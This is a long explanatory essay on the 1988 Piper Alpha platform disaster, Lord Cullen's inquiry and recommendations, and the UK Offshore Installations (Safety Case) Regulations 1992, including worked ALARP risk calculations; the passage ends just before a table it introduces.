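# Piper Alpha, the Cullen Report and the start of the offshore safety case regime

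## What happened on Piper Alpha, and why did so many people die?

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British sector of the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. On the night of 6 July 1988 it exploded, burned and largely collapsed into the sea, killing 167 people. No other offshore oil accident has killed as many. The government appointed a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry, and his report of November 1990 changed how Britain regulates offshore safety. Under the regime that followed, every company running an offshore installation has to submit a "safety case" to a regulator, showing that it has identified the major hazards and controls them. Much of that regime responds to what went wrong on Piper Alpha over about two hours that night.

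### The platform and its pipelines

Occidental, an American oil company, operated the platform, which began producing in December 1976 and sent its oil by pipeline to the Flotta terminal in Orkney. Its designers had planned only for oil. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018), the field proved so productive that Occidental asked to raise its output, and it got permission on condition that it export the accompanying gas instead of burning it off. Gas export began in December 1978.

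This meant adding a lot of equipment. Separators removed gas from the crude oil, compressors raised its pressure, and the gas then expanded and cooled until its heavier fractions turned to liquid. This liquid, called condensate, was mostly propane on Piper Alpha and would quickly turn into flammable vapour if it leaked. Two pumps, A and B, stood side by side to inject the condensate into the oil line to Flotta. One ran while the other was kept as a spare.

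The main production deck held four modules in a row: the wellheads in A, the oil separators in B, the gas compressors in C, and the control room and generators in D. The living quarters stood above D, and the condensate pumps sat on the deck below C. The gas plant was therefore next to the control room and close to the living quarters. Macleod and Richardson criticise the conversion on this point. The original safety design was based on fire as the worst case, and nobody effectively revisited that assumption when gas processing added the risk of an explosion.

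Piper Alpha was also a junction for gas pipelines. Gas from Texaco's Tartan platform came aboard and went on towards the Scottish coast through MCP-01, a platform run by the French company Total. Another gas line led to Claymore, a second Occidental platform. Each pipeline reached the deck through a riser, the section that climbs from the sea bed to the platform. *Background* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990), by an engineer whose firm investigated the disaster for the Crown, lists the contents of these lines, which were far larger than anything the platform itself held.

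| Pipeline | Diameter | Length | Contents | Riser failed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas from Tartan | 18 inches | 11.5 miles | 450 tonnes | 22:20 |
| Gas to MCP-01 | 18 inches | 33.5 miles | 1,280 tonnes | 22:50 |
| Gas to and from Claymore | 16 inches | 21.5 miles | 260 tonnes | 23:20 |
| Oil to Flotta | 30 inches | 127 miles | 70,000 tonnes | 23:00 to 23:30 |

### The pump, the valve and two permits

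On 3 July Occidental shut down part of the gas plant for maintenance and kept the platform producing in an older mode, with surplus gas going to the flare. The condensate pumps stayed in service.

When people repair equipment on a platform that is still producing, they usually use permits to work, which are written authorisations for particular jobs, to keep the repairs and production from interfering with each other. Staff issue permits from a central point and are meant to see a permit signed off before they put the equipment back into use. On 6 July pump A had two permits. One covered maintenance on the pump, which had a vibrating coupling. The other covered its pressure safety valve, which opens to release excess pressure and was due for recertification. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a condensed version of Cullen's report, neither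 permit referred to the other.

Workers took the valve out in the early afternoon and apparently covered the open pipe with a blind flange, a metal plate bolted over the end. They had the valve recertified but ran out of time to refit it. Around the evening shift change, their supervisor suspended the permit until the next day and returned it to the control room without telling the operators the status of the job. Occidental's procedure required maintenance and operating staff to inspect the site and sign the permit together. In practice, the operators were busy with their own handover at that hour, and maintenance staff had taken to signing the form and leaving it. At the handover, the outgoing shift mentioned the work on the pump but not the valve, which nobody had recorded in the logs.

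Suspended permits went to the safety office, where staff filed them by trade rather than location, so even an operator who went to look might have missed the relevant one. Looking at the pump would not have helped much either, because the valve's normal position was on another deck, about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres away.

At about 21:45 pump B shut itself down, and the night shift tried and failed to restart it. They knew that pump A was out for maintenance but that work on the pump itself had not begun, and Macleod and Richardson think it was reasonable for them to consider using it. A production supervisor collected pump A's permit and signed it off, and the maintenance supervisor signed after him. To bring pump A back, the men only had to restore its electricity and open the gas-operated valves on either side. Nobody had locked those valves shut or put a solid plate in the pipe.

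A minute or two before the explosion, a gas alarm sounded for one of the compressors in Module C, and an operator went up to look. More gas alarms went off in the last seconds before the gas ignited at about 22:00.

This account is part evidence and part inference. Survivors testified to the failure of pump B, the signing of the permit and the order of the alarms. But no senior manager from the platform survived, nor did anyone who saw the gas cloud in Module C, and investigators judged it impractical to raise the equipment from the sea bed. Vielvoye (1990), reporting on the inquiry's findings in the week after publication, noted that the missing wreckage and witnesses left several explanations open. Cullen inferred that the most likely cause was condensate that the men let back into pump A, which then escaped from a flange that was not leak-tight. As little as 30 kilograms may have escaped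 over thirty seconds.

One rival explanation involved hydrates, ice-like solids that form when water and gas meet under pressure. Operators inject methanol to prevent them, but a leaking methanol pump had roughly halved part of the supply between about 16:00 and 20:00 that day. Hydrates could have stopped pump B and then blocked the pipework behind its safety valve until the valve burst. Sylvester-Evans reports that the Crown's lawyers thought this technically feasible but unlikely, because it required a complex chain of events and the survivors' evidence counted against it.

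A civil case over compensation later gave Cullen's inference some support. In 1997 another Scottish judge, Lord Caplan, also traced the leak to an insecure flange and a repressurised pump, as The Herald's *Hero and colleague take the rap for explosions which left 167 dead* reported. Caplan had not seen Cullen's report and had heard witnesses whom Cullen had not, but both judges lacked the same physical evidence. Caplan also blamed two of the dead men for negligence, which Cullen had not done, and this shocked their families and friends.

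### How the fire spread

A leak of that size need not destroy a platform, but this one destroyed Piper Alpha because each barrier that might have contained the damage failed or was missing.

The explosion immediately broke through the walls on both sides of Module C. The wall between Modules C and D was rated to hold back a fire for six hours, and the other module walls for four and a half, but none was rated for an explosion. On the Module D side, the blast wrecked the control room and knocked out the main power, much of the emergency power and the communications. On the Module B side, flying fragments cut a condensate line and small oil pipes, and within seconds crude oil was burning under a cloud of black smoke. In *Historic Incidents That Illustrate the Breaches in Defence in Depth*, Crawley gives his personal view that the production area was originally open to the wind and that the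 firewalls were added later, after a change in the rules on fire water. If so, the walls also reduced the ventilation that would have thinned a gas leak.

No water from the platform's own system reached the fire. For years the staff had switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual start whenever divers were in the sea, because they feared an intake would suck a diver in. Diving was so routine that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. After the explosion, someone had to start them by hand, and smoke and flames drove back the men who tried.

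It is uncertain how much the manual setting mattered. Macleod and Richardson argue that water could not have put out an oil fire but might have cooled the steel and pipes for long enough to prevent or delay what followed. Crawley calls the manual setting a "potential red herring" because the explosion had probably damaged the water system. Tests in May 1988 had also found that about half the sprinkler heads were blocked in the module where the fire later burned worst.

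The neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, also exported oil through the line to Flotta, joining it some way from Piper Alpha. The shutdown valve on Piper Alpha's end of that line appears not to have closed tightly, so oil ran backwards onto the burning platform, spilled to the deck below and made a pool fire beside the gas pipes. The managers on Tartan and Claymore knew of trouble on Piper Alpha but not how bad it was. They expected an order to shut down if one was needed, but Piper Alpha had lost the means to send it. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00.

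Macleod and Richardson believe that shutting down the oil earlier would probably have made a difference. Crawley is more doubtful, because oil in a long pipeline is slightly compressed and continues to flow from a leak after pumping stops. He estimates that about 50 tonnes was stored this way, while the fire was consuming about 20 tonnes an hour, so the leak could have fed the fire for more than two hours with every neighbouring pump switched off. There was also little time to act. The first riser burst at 22:20, and the other platforms would have had to respond well within twenty minutes to prevent that. Venting the gas lines would not have helped, because they held so much gas that emptying them would have taken several days, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety.

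The gas lines had emergency shutdown valves on the platform, but the fire heated the unprotected pipe between these valves and the sea bed. Closing a valve could keep gas out of the platform's equipment. If the pipe broke below the valve, however, everything in the pipeline could still escape through the hole.

The Tartan riser burst at about 22:20, initially releasing about 3 tonnes of gas a second. A fireball more than 150 metres across rose over Piper Alpha, and after that the platform could not be saved. The MCP-01 riser burst at 22:50. That explosion destroyed a fast rescue boat from the standby vessel Sandhaven, killing two of its three crew and six men they had just pulled from the water. The platform's structural steel had no fireproofing, and the structure was already giving way when the Claymore line burst at about 23:20. The derrick fell, the centre sagged, and the main accommodation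 block toppled into the sea. By morning only the wellhead module was still standing.

### The accommodation

Most of the crew were off duty in the living quarters when the explosion happened. It threw some of them out of bed. They followed their training and gathered in the galley, on the top floor of the main block beneath the helicopter deck, to wait for evacuation by air. The emergency planners had assumed that most people would leave by helicopter in any emergency. Smoke covered the helicopter deck within about a minute, and no helicopter could land.

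Smoke also cut off the lifeboats, and nobody managed to launch a lifeboat or a life raft. Some survivors had never been taught where the rafts were or how to use them. Tharos, a large support vessel with powerful water cannon, lay close by, but its crew were slow to act because they had received no message from the platform. The vessel then lost nearly all its power for several minutes because the demand on its generators was too great.

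The air in the galley grew steadily worse, and no order came. Cullen found that no one ever made a systematic attempt to lead the men out. The offshore installation manager, who commanded the platform, died that night, so any account of his reasons is guesswork. Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* quotes the Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who suspects that he knew the exits were blocked and that this contributed to his panic.

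The survivors found their own way to the sea. About thirty, mostly divers and men working on the lower decks or near the control room, climbed down knotted ropes at the north-west corner or jumped when the Tartan riser burst. By Sylvester-Evans's count, about 28 others escaped after that first riser failure, at much greater risk: eight from the south-west corner, five who jumped 174 feet from the helicopter deck, and about fifteen who jumped from other parts of the platform as it collapsed.

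These late escapes fit Cullen's view that an instruction to get out by any means might have significantly reduced the deaths in the accommodation. Hansard (1990) records the energy secretary, John Wakeham, giving that view when he presented the report to Parliament. Men who left could still die, as the six in the Sandhaven's boat did. But people were still getting off alive more than an hour after the first explosion. Nobody who stayed in the accommodation block survived, and at least 81 men were inside when it fell into the sea.

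Of the 226 people on board, 165 died and 61 survived. Two rescuers from the Sandhaven also died, bringing the death toll to 167. Some sources give totals of 229 people and 62 survivors, probably because they include the three crew of the rescue boat, one of whom lived. Smoke inhalation killed 109 people, drowning 13, and injuries including burns 11. Doctors could not establish the cause of death in four cases, and 30 bodies were never found.

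### What started it and what killed

Smoke killed 109 of the 137 people whose bodies were recovered, so most of the dead must have survived the first explosion. A missing valve and a permit that nobody saw probably explain the explosion, but they don't explain the death toll. *Process Safety*, a retrospective from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the gas in the three high-pressure pipelines. The shelter also contributed, because it filled with smoke and had no usable way out.

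The inquiry's programme reflected this. Its second part, on the lessons to be learnt, took 47 days of evidence under ten headings. One was work permits and shift handovers. Others covered explosions and how to limit their effects, fire protection, emergency shutdown, pipeline risers, emergency power, and accommodation and safe refuges. The last three covered how companies assess and manage safety and how the state oversees them.

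## What did Lord Cullen find, and what did he recommend?

Cecil Parkinson, the energy secretary, appointed Lord Cullen on 13 July 1988, a week after the disaster. Cullen had to establish why it happened and how to prevent another. Regulations of 1974 gave the inquiry full powers to summon witnesses, collect evidence and make recommendations (Hansard, 1988). Cullen sat for 180 days between November 1988 and February 1990, according to The National Archives' *Piper Alpha Public Inquiry*. Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity* gives the number of witnesses as 260.

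The government published Cullen's report on 12 November 1990 in two volumes. The first covers the disaster and its background, and the second lists 106 recommendations. Ministers accepted all of them the same day. Cullen mainly criticised the company that ran the platform and the government department that inspected it.

### Occidental

The permit system and shift handover that failed on 6 July had failed before. On 7 September 1987, ten months earlier, a contract rigger had died in an accident on Piper Alpha. In a speech in Aberdeen in 2018, Cullen recalled that the night shift had improvised during a lifting job without getting an additional permit, and that the day shift had not told them enough. Occidental set up a board of inquiry, but its members did not examine how the maintenance lead hands passed information to each other. The company pleaded guilty and paid a fine. It took some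 corrective action, but this had no lasting effect on how people worked.

According to Macleod and Richardson, the inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not follow it, that they were not adequately trained in it, and that nobody monitored it. Signatures and gas test results were often missing from the forms. Ken Eastham, a Labour MP, went through the report in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1991) and noted that the contractor responsible for the work on the safety valve had received no permit training from his own company.

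Managers onshore believed the system worked because the platform's lead safety operator, who monitored it, reported no problems. They did not check for themselves. Yet a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about it at a meeting at company headquarters earlier in 1988, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety. Cullen criticised senior managers for being too easily satisfied and for taking an absence of complaints as evidence of safety.

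Occidental had more explicit warnings about the gas pipelines. In 1986 consultants advised the company that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight. In 1987 a member of its loss prevention department warned of an even greater danger to the people on board and to the plans for abandoning the platform. Early in 1988 the facilities engineering manager advised that a fire fed by a large stock of oil or gas could destroy the platform's structural strength within 10 to 15 minutes.

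Management did not accept that this would happen. It had rejected as impractical both fireproofing for the structural steel and subsea isolation valves, which can shut a pipeline at the sea bed, below the reach of a platform fire. It relied instead on the platform's shutdown valves and a limited water deluge system. Three sets of people had described the danger in writing within about two years, so recognising it did not require hindsight. Cullen criticised managers for responding with a qualitative opinion when they should have identified and assessed the hazards systematically, which he called "a dangerously superficial approach". He did not require them to have believed every warning.

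Emergency preparation was also poor. Safety staff were supposed to brief new arrivals, but often they just handed over a booklet, much of it out of date or irrelevant to Piper Alpha. Evacuation drills were due every week, yet only 13 appear in the records for one six-month period. Nobody had held a full-scale shutdown drill for three years. A fire protection audit in 1983 had recommended that Occidental stop leaving the fire pumps on manual, but the pumps stayed that way. Staff had known since 1984 that the sprinkler heads were getting blocked, and the work to replace the pipes fell behind schedule.

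### The Department of Energy

British offshore safety law had grown out of an earlier accident, the collapse of the exploration rig Sea Gem. The inquiry into that accident led to the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971. Barrell (1992) explains in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the Act created the post of offshore installation manager, with powers like those of a ship's master. Ministers then added separate regulations on operations, emergency procedures, construction and other matters. By the time of the Cullen inquiry, the Department of Energy, the Department of Transport, the Civil Aviation Authority and the bodies that certified installations all shared responsibility for regulating offshore safety.

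A committee under Dr J. H. Burgoyne had criticised these divided responsibilities in 1980. It wanted regulations that set objectives and a single agency to enforce them. The majority chose the Department of Energy, but two members preferred the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated workplace safety on land. The government followed the majority.

Cullen found "virtually no progress" towards goal-setting regulations since 1980. He also found that the Department's policy had kept offshore regulation away from the mainstream of modern safety law. Labour's energy spokesman, Frank Dobson, read out these passages in the Commons. In the same debate, Alick Buchanan-Smith, who had been the minister responsible in the early 1980s, gave a more favourable account, saying that the government had adopted 69 of Burgoyne's 70 recommendations.

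Department inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the explosion. They sampled parts of the installation and inferred the state of the whole. Vielvoye quotes Cullen's verdict that the inspections were "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors had missed clear-cut deficiencies that were easy to find. John Wakeham, energy secretary when the report came out, told MPs that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of the inspection system in its own terms, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Cullen's verdict.

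Staffing was part of the problem. Cullen referred to persistent undermanning, but the best-known figures come from the opposition in Parliament. Hansard (1990) records Dobson saying on publication day that the Department had employed eight professional full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster, and that nine of the 46 jobs in its safety section had been vacant. Wakeham answered in November that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980 and that more than 120 officials worked on safety. Four months after publication, Dobson put the number of field inspectors at six. The two men were probably counting different jobs, and Wakeham's figures were for 1990.

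However, Cullen doubted "in a fundamental sense" whether this type of inspection could ever assess how well an operator managed safety, so more inspectors would not have satisfied him.

Some critics, including Ernie Ross, another Labour MP, argued that the Department of Energy's safety staff felt the same pressure to maximise production as their colleagues, because the Department was also responsible for getting oil out of the North Sea. Cullen did not adopt this explanation. Wakeham reported that Cullen found no evidence that the Department put production before safety, and that he had other reasons for choosing a new regulator. Wakeham had an interest in stressing this, since it was his department, but it means that Cullen's case for reform did not depend on showing that the old regulator was biased.

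### Why the operator should have to make the case

Cullen's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Only the operator can control the hazards on an installation.
2. Inspectors who sample the hardware cannot tell whether the operator manages safety well.
3. Fixed rules go out of date, and they impose particular solutions where they should set objectives.
4. Therefore the operator should have to demonstrate that its installation is safe, and the regulator should test that demonstration.

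The claim about control is mostly practical. An operator designs the plant, hires and trains the people, and decides every day what to repair and what to run, while a regulator visits only occasionally. Wakeham summarised Cullen as saying that a regulator cannot be expected to take direct responsibility for the continuing management of safety.

Piper Alpha is the main evidence about inspection by sampling. An inspector who examines a pump learns the condition of that pump on that day. The permit system failed in how people filled in forms, talked at shift changes and followed up complaints, and an inspector could examine a great deal of sound equipment without noticing any of this. The evidence is imperfect because the inspections that failed were also understaffed and badly guided. A better-resourced inspectorate using the same method might have caught the more obvious defects, but it would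 still have had trouble finding out why Occidental's managers did nothing about the warnings they received.

*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) gives two examples from British factory law that show the difference between prescriptive and goal-setting rules. A prescriptive rule of 1965 barred the use of a power press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. A goal-setting rule with much older origins required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely, but left them to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Wilkinson notes that many people credited the power press rules, together with active enforcement, with a dramatic fall in accidents. So prescription can work well when the machines are alike and the danger is familiar.

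Offshore installations vary much more than power presses do, and their owners keep altering them. Cullen thought detailed rules lagged behind the technology and discouraged sound innovations. He also saw a danger that companies would put complying with the rules ahead of the wider question of whether people were safe.

In a paragraph quoted in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment* (Wendes, 1992), Cullen described the safety case as primarily a way for a company to assure itself that its operations are safe, and only secondarily a way to demonstrate this to the regulator. He added that the workforce and the public could legitimately expect such a demonstration.

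The obvious objection is that this trusts the company that failed. Occidental's managers already believed that their platform was safe, and requiring them to write down their reasons might only have produced a longer statement of that belief. A similar worry applied to the Robens committee of 1972, whose report led to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The committee had also wanted employers to take more responsibility, partly because it thought that managers and workers had a natural common interest in safety. The sociologists Nichols and Armstrong tested that assumption by studying five accidents at a factory with a progressive management (Whyte, 1999, *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety*). All five had happened while workers were trying to maintain or restore production, as the men who turned to pump A on Piper Alpha were.

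Cullen recommended outside checks on the operator's safety case. The regulator would have to accept the safety case, not just receive it. Acceptance would depend on minimum standards, and Barrell reports that Cullen wanted these to be tough because they would be one of the main pressures for improvement. The operator would have to audit its own safety management. The regulator would review those audits, carry out more where it saw a need, and inspect the installation to see the results. Specialists would do this work, because inspectors need to understand the analysis to challenge it.

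Under a safety case regime, the operator chooses its own controls, but once the regulator has accepted them, they bind the operator much as a prescriptive rule would. Wilkinson, an Australian offshore safety official, therefore denies that such a regime amounts to self-regulation.

I think the audit is the most important of these checks, because acceptance tests only a document. The inquiry had found that practice was quite different from the written permit procedure, so it could hardly rely on documents alone. This approach also depends on a regulator with enough skilled people, which Britain did not have offshore in 1988.

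### Older models on land

Britain had used safety cases for years in other industries. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and a standard licence condition requires the licensee to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

The chemical industry followed after two accidents. In 1974 an explosion destroyed a plant at Flixborough in England and killed 28 workers. HSE set up a committee of experts, which proposed in 1976 that companies should identify major hazards, prevent or control them, and prepare to limit the harm if control failed. That year a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy prompted a European directive, which British thinking strongly influenced. Britain implemented the directive through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984. These required manufacturers to write a safety report on their dangerous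 substances, their management system, the accidents that could happen and the measures against them. The regulations did not apply offshore.

According to *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* (Mansfield, 1992), Cullen wanted offshore safety cases to broadly follow the 1984 onshore model, but with stricter requirements. A chemical company only had to submit its report, whereas an offshore operator would need the regulator to accept its safety case. Barrell adds that the onshore reports had to give certain information, while the offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate.

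Some of the extra demands come from the physical setting. People on land can usually move away from a fire, and the emergency services can drive to it. Offshore workers sleep beside the plant and may have nowhere to go but the sea. Mansfield estimates that they are exposed to the plant's hazards for about 4,000 hours a year, compared with 2,000 for a worker onshore.

Cullen's main ideas, a single regulator and formal safety assessments, already had industry support. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reports that the UK Offshore Operators Association had proposed both to the inquiry.

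### The recommendations

The first recommendation was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Behind the document lies a formal safety assessment, in which the operator works systematically through the major hazards, their causes and their consequences. The safety case presents the results and has to show three things:

- that the company's safety management system is adequate for both the design and the operation of the installation;
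- that the operator has identified the potential major hazards and controls them;
- that people on board have a temporary refuge and a safe means of evacuation, escape and rescue.

The safety management system had to set out the company's safety objectives, how the company would achieve them, the performance standards it expected and how it would monitor them. New installations could not start operating until the regulator had accepted their safety cases. Operators of existing installations had to submit safety cases as soon as practicable, and mobile rigs needed them too. Operators would have to update each case regularly and after any significant change. This updating requirement would have made Occidental reconsider the explosion risk when it converted Piper Alpha to handle gas.

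Cullen wanted companies to look for serious weaknesses without waiting for the new law, and he called for four studies "forthwith". Mansfield lists them, and each corresponds to something that went wrong on Piper Alpha.

| Study | What the operator had to examine | The failure on Piper Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Fire risk | How fires could develop and how to control them | An oil fire spread to the gas risers |
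| Emergency systems | Whether key systems would survive long enough for people to escape | The explosion knocked out power, communications and the control room |
| Smoke and gas ingress | Whether smoke or gas could enter the accommodation | Smoke filled the living quarters |
| Evacuation, escape and rescue | Whether people could leave and reach safety | Smoke cut off the helicopter deck and lifeboats |

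The temporary refuge, which Cullen called the temporary safe refuge, was to protect people while someone assessed the emergency and prepared an evacuation. It would normally be the accommodation area. On an existing platform, providing a refuge could mean better fire protection, ventilation, emergency power and lighting, and smoke and gas alarms. The people inside would also need equipment to monitor and control the emergency, and protected routes to the lifeboats. On Piper Alpha, a refuge that only kept smoke out for a while would not have been enough, because nobody took charge of getting the men off.

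Cullen recommended that the main regulations should set goals and that official guidance should be advisory. He still recommended fixed minimums where he thought they made sense, such as lifeboat space for 150 per cent of the people on board and a smokehood for everyone that gave at least ten minutes' protection. Permit systems could vary between companies, but all had to include a procedure for locking and tagging isolation valves, which might have stopped the night shift from opening the valves on pump A.

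Cullen's treatment of subsea isolation valves shows what goal-setting meant in practice. He declined to make them compulsory immediately, although much of the industry expected him to require them on most pipelines. Instead, operators would have to show that they had made adequate provision against the hazards from risers and pipelines, and he asked for research to make the valves cheaper and more reliable. This allowed operators to use a better solution where a particular installation had one. It also left the first judgement about cost with companies like Occidental, which had already rejected the valves as impractical, so the results would depend heavily on how hard the regulator pressed them.

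Cullen recommended that the regulator be a single body, set up as a separate division of HSE with its own specialist inspectorate and a chief executive reporting to HSE's director general. He agreed with Burgoyne's two dissenters on this point, though according to Wakeham only "on balance".

The recommendations on the workforce were more cautious. Cullen believed safety offshore depended on the commitment of everyone who worked there, and he wanted the law to protect safety representatives from victimisation, as it already protected people engaged in trade union activities. Regulations made in 1989 let the whole workforce of an installation elect these representatives. The unions wanted the onshore system, in which they appointed the representatives. Cullen thought union appointments "could be of some benefit", but few offshore workers belonged to a union and few employers recognised one,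 so a switch would have left much of the workforce without representatives. He kept the elections and supported the government's plan to review them after two years.

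## How did the 1992 Regulations work?

In April 1991, five months after Cullen reported and before the new law was in place, HSE formed an Offshore Safety Division to take over the safety work of the Departments of Energy and Transport. The employment secretary took responsibility for offshore safety, so the same minister no longer oversaw both safety and oil production.

The Division's chief executive, Barrell, said it started with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors. He wanted about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise the budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

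Parliament passed two Acts in March 1992. The Offshore Safety Act let HSE enforce offshore law in its own right, after a year of enforcing it as an agent of the Employment Department. The Act also brought the old offshore rules under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, so that ministers could replace them with goal-setting regulations. The Offshore Safety (Protection against Victimisation) Act made it unfair to dismiss offshore workers for acting as safety representatives or serving on a safety committee. It also protected them against lesser penalties.

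HSE's parent body, the Health and Safety Commission, had published draft safety case regulations that February and received more than 100 responses. Some respondents complained that the rules on the temporary refuge suited only large production platforms. Barrell answered that each company would work out what refuge its own installation needed and then justify it, but he would not drop minimum standards altogether.

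### Who submitted a safety case, and when

Ministers made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* on 16 November 1992, and almost all of them came into force on 31 May 1993. The operator had to submit the safety case for a fixed installation, and the owner for a mobile one. The Regulations treated floating production platforms as fixed, so their operators had to submit the safety cases.

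A fixed installation needed a safety case at three stages: design, operation and abandonment. Under Regulation 7, an operator had to send HSE the abandonment case at least six months before taking the installation out of use, and could not go ahead until HSE had accepted it. Installations also needed a case for a "combined operation", in which they worked together temporarily and work on one could endanger people on another.

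The design case let HSE comment while changes were still cheap, but companies found it hard to time. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) records 13 design cases by March 1995, some of which arrived too late to have much effect on the project. A company could not write a detailed case until it had a detailed design, and by then it had made many of the decisions.

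More than 200 installations were already operating, and HSE could not assess them all at once. Their duty holders had until 30 November 1993 to submit a safety case and could then keep operating without acceptance until 30 November 1995. HSE received all 216 cases on time. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* gives the end of this transition as November 1994. That must be a mistake, because the article also describes a two-year period for assessing cases that HSE had only just received. After the transition, it was a crime to operate an installation without an accepted safety case.

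### What the case had to show

Every safety case had to demonstrate four things under regulation 8:

- that the management system was adequate to ensure compliance with health and safety law;
- that the company had adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- that it had identified all the hazards that could cause a major accident;
- that it had evaluated the risks and had taken, or would take, measures to reduce them to the lowest level that was reasonably practicable.

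The audits had to be independent of the managers who ran the operation. Barrell expected auditors to check whether people met the company's standards and whether those standards were good enough.

The 1992 Regulations defined a "major accident" as any of the following:

- a fire, explosion or release of a dangerous substance that involves death or serious injury;
- major damage to the structure or the plant fixed to it, or any loss of stability;
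- a helicopter collision with the installation;
- certain diving emergencies, such as the failure of a diver's life support or the detachment of a diving bell;
- any other event from a work activity that involves death or serious injury to five or more people.

This definition left out many accidents that kill offshore workers one at a time. The rigger's death on Piper Alpha in 1987 would probably not have counted, because it happened during a lifting job and killed one man. The company would still have had to show that its management system dealt with that kind of work, since the first demonstration covered all of health and safety law.

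Schedule 2 of the Regulations, *Particulars to be Included in a Safety Case*, listed 14 items for a fixed installation in operation. Several were basic facts, such as scale diagrams, a plan of the location and the maximum number of people on board. Others dealt with dangers that had been decisive on Piper Alpha. The operator had to describe any pipeline that could cause a major accident, as well as the refuge and evacuation arrangements that Cullen had called for.

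The operator also had to state performance standards and support its case with a quantitative risk assessment (QRA). Finally, it had to list any remedial work still to be done, with a date for finishing it. This list became important in practice because HSE could accept a case for a platform that still needed improvement, as long as the operator committed to a timetable.

Safety representatives gained rights to see the case, and the company had to consult them about it.

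### Keeping to the case

Once HSE had accepted a safety case, regulation 10 required the duty holder to ensure that people followed the health and safety procedures and arrangements described in it. If Occidental had described its permit system in an accepted case, the company would have committed an offence when its staff ignored the procedure.

A company could defend itself in two ways. It could prove that following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety, and that there was no time to revise the case. This defence matters in an emergency, when following the written procedure may be the wrong thing to do. Alternatively, the company could prove that someone else had failed in the legal duty to co-operate, and that it had taken all reasonable precautions itself.

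A major modification required a revised safety case, which HSE had to accept. Mondaq's *New safety case regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry* adds that operators had to resubmit every case after three years.

### What acceptance meant

Under the 1992 Regulations, HSE accepted a safety case by notifying the sender that it was "satisfied with the case for health and safety" made in the document, but it did not certify the platform.

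The onshore rules of 1984 did not require HSE to accept a chemical plant's report, so the plant could run whether or not HSE was satisfied with it. During the consultation, some people objected to HSE going further offshore than it did onshore. Barrell replied that it would be inconsistent to require a demonstration of safety and then decline to judge it.

HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, which advises inspectors on the later version of the law, describes acceptance as a professional judgement that "does not mean that the installation is safe". It says that to "demonstrate" something means to show it, not to prove it. Inspectors rely on what the company has written and any clarifications it makes during the assessment, and do not verify this information at that stage. The guidance therefore treats a deliberately misleading case as a serious offence.

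The guidance allows inspectors to refuse a safety case if the management system is unlikely to ensure compliance, if the hazard analysis is too poor to support decisions, or if the company could reasonably do more to reduce the risk. The last ground often depends on weighing safety against cost.

### How much safety is reasonably practicable?

British law requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The 1974 Act does not define the phrase, so its meaning comes from court judgments. Barrell explained that a company may weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of avoiding it. The company may leave out a measure only if these are so disproportionate to the risk that requiring the measure would be unreasonable. It has to prove that it has done everything reasonably practicable.

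QRA supplies numbers for this comparison. Analysts identify the hazards, estimate how often each could cause an accident, and calculate how much harm would follow. They often express the result as potential loss of life (PLL), the expected number of deaths a year on the installation, or as individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person there is killed.

Suppose a platform has a gas riser with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill 40 people. The potential loss of life (PLL) from this hazard is 0.001 × 40, or 0.04 deaths a year. Two crews of 100 take turns on the platform, so 200 people share the risk. Their average individual risk is 0.04 ÷ 200, or 2 in 10,000 a year.

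HSE's totals for real installations were higher, partly because they covered many hazards and two crews per installation. HSE took the figures from the safety cases of 13 installations. Before remedial work, individual risk ranged from 2.5 to 52 in 10,000 a year. One platform dating from 1978 had 155 people on board and an individual risk of 39 in 10,000. For two crews, that gives a PLL of about 1.2 deaths a year.

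Suppose the company in the example could fit a valve on the sea bed that made the fatal fire ten times less likely. The PLL would fall from 0.04 to 0.004, so the valve would prevent 0.036 deaths a year, or 0.72 over 20 years.

Suppose also that preventing one death is worth £2 million, and that a cost becomes grossly disproportionate when it exceeds ten times the benefit. The valve's benefit is then 0.72 × £2 million, or £1.44 million, so the company must buy it unless it costs more than £14.4 million.

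- A valve costing £1 million is worth buying even on an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, so the company must fit it.
- A valve costing £5 million costs about 3.5 times the benefit. An ordinary comparison would reject it, but the company must still fit it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate.
- A valve costing £30 million costs about 21 times the benefit, so the company may leave it out.

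The choice of multiple can change the decision. If gross disproportion began at three times the benefit, the cut-off would drop to £4.3 million and the company could decline to install the £5 million valve. The Regulations did not set a multiple or a value for a life.

The answer is at least as sensitive to the assumed frequency of the fire. The next table keeps the £5 million valve and the multiple of ten, and changes only the frequency.

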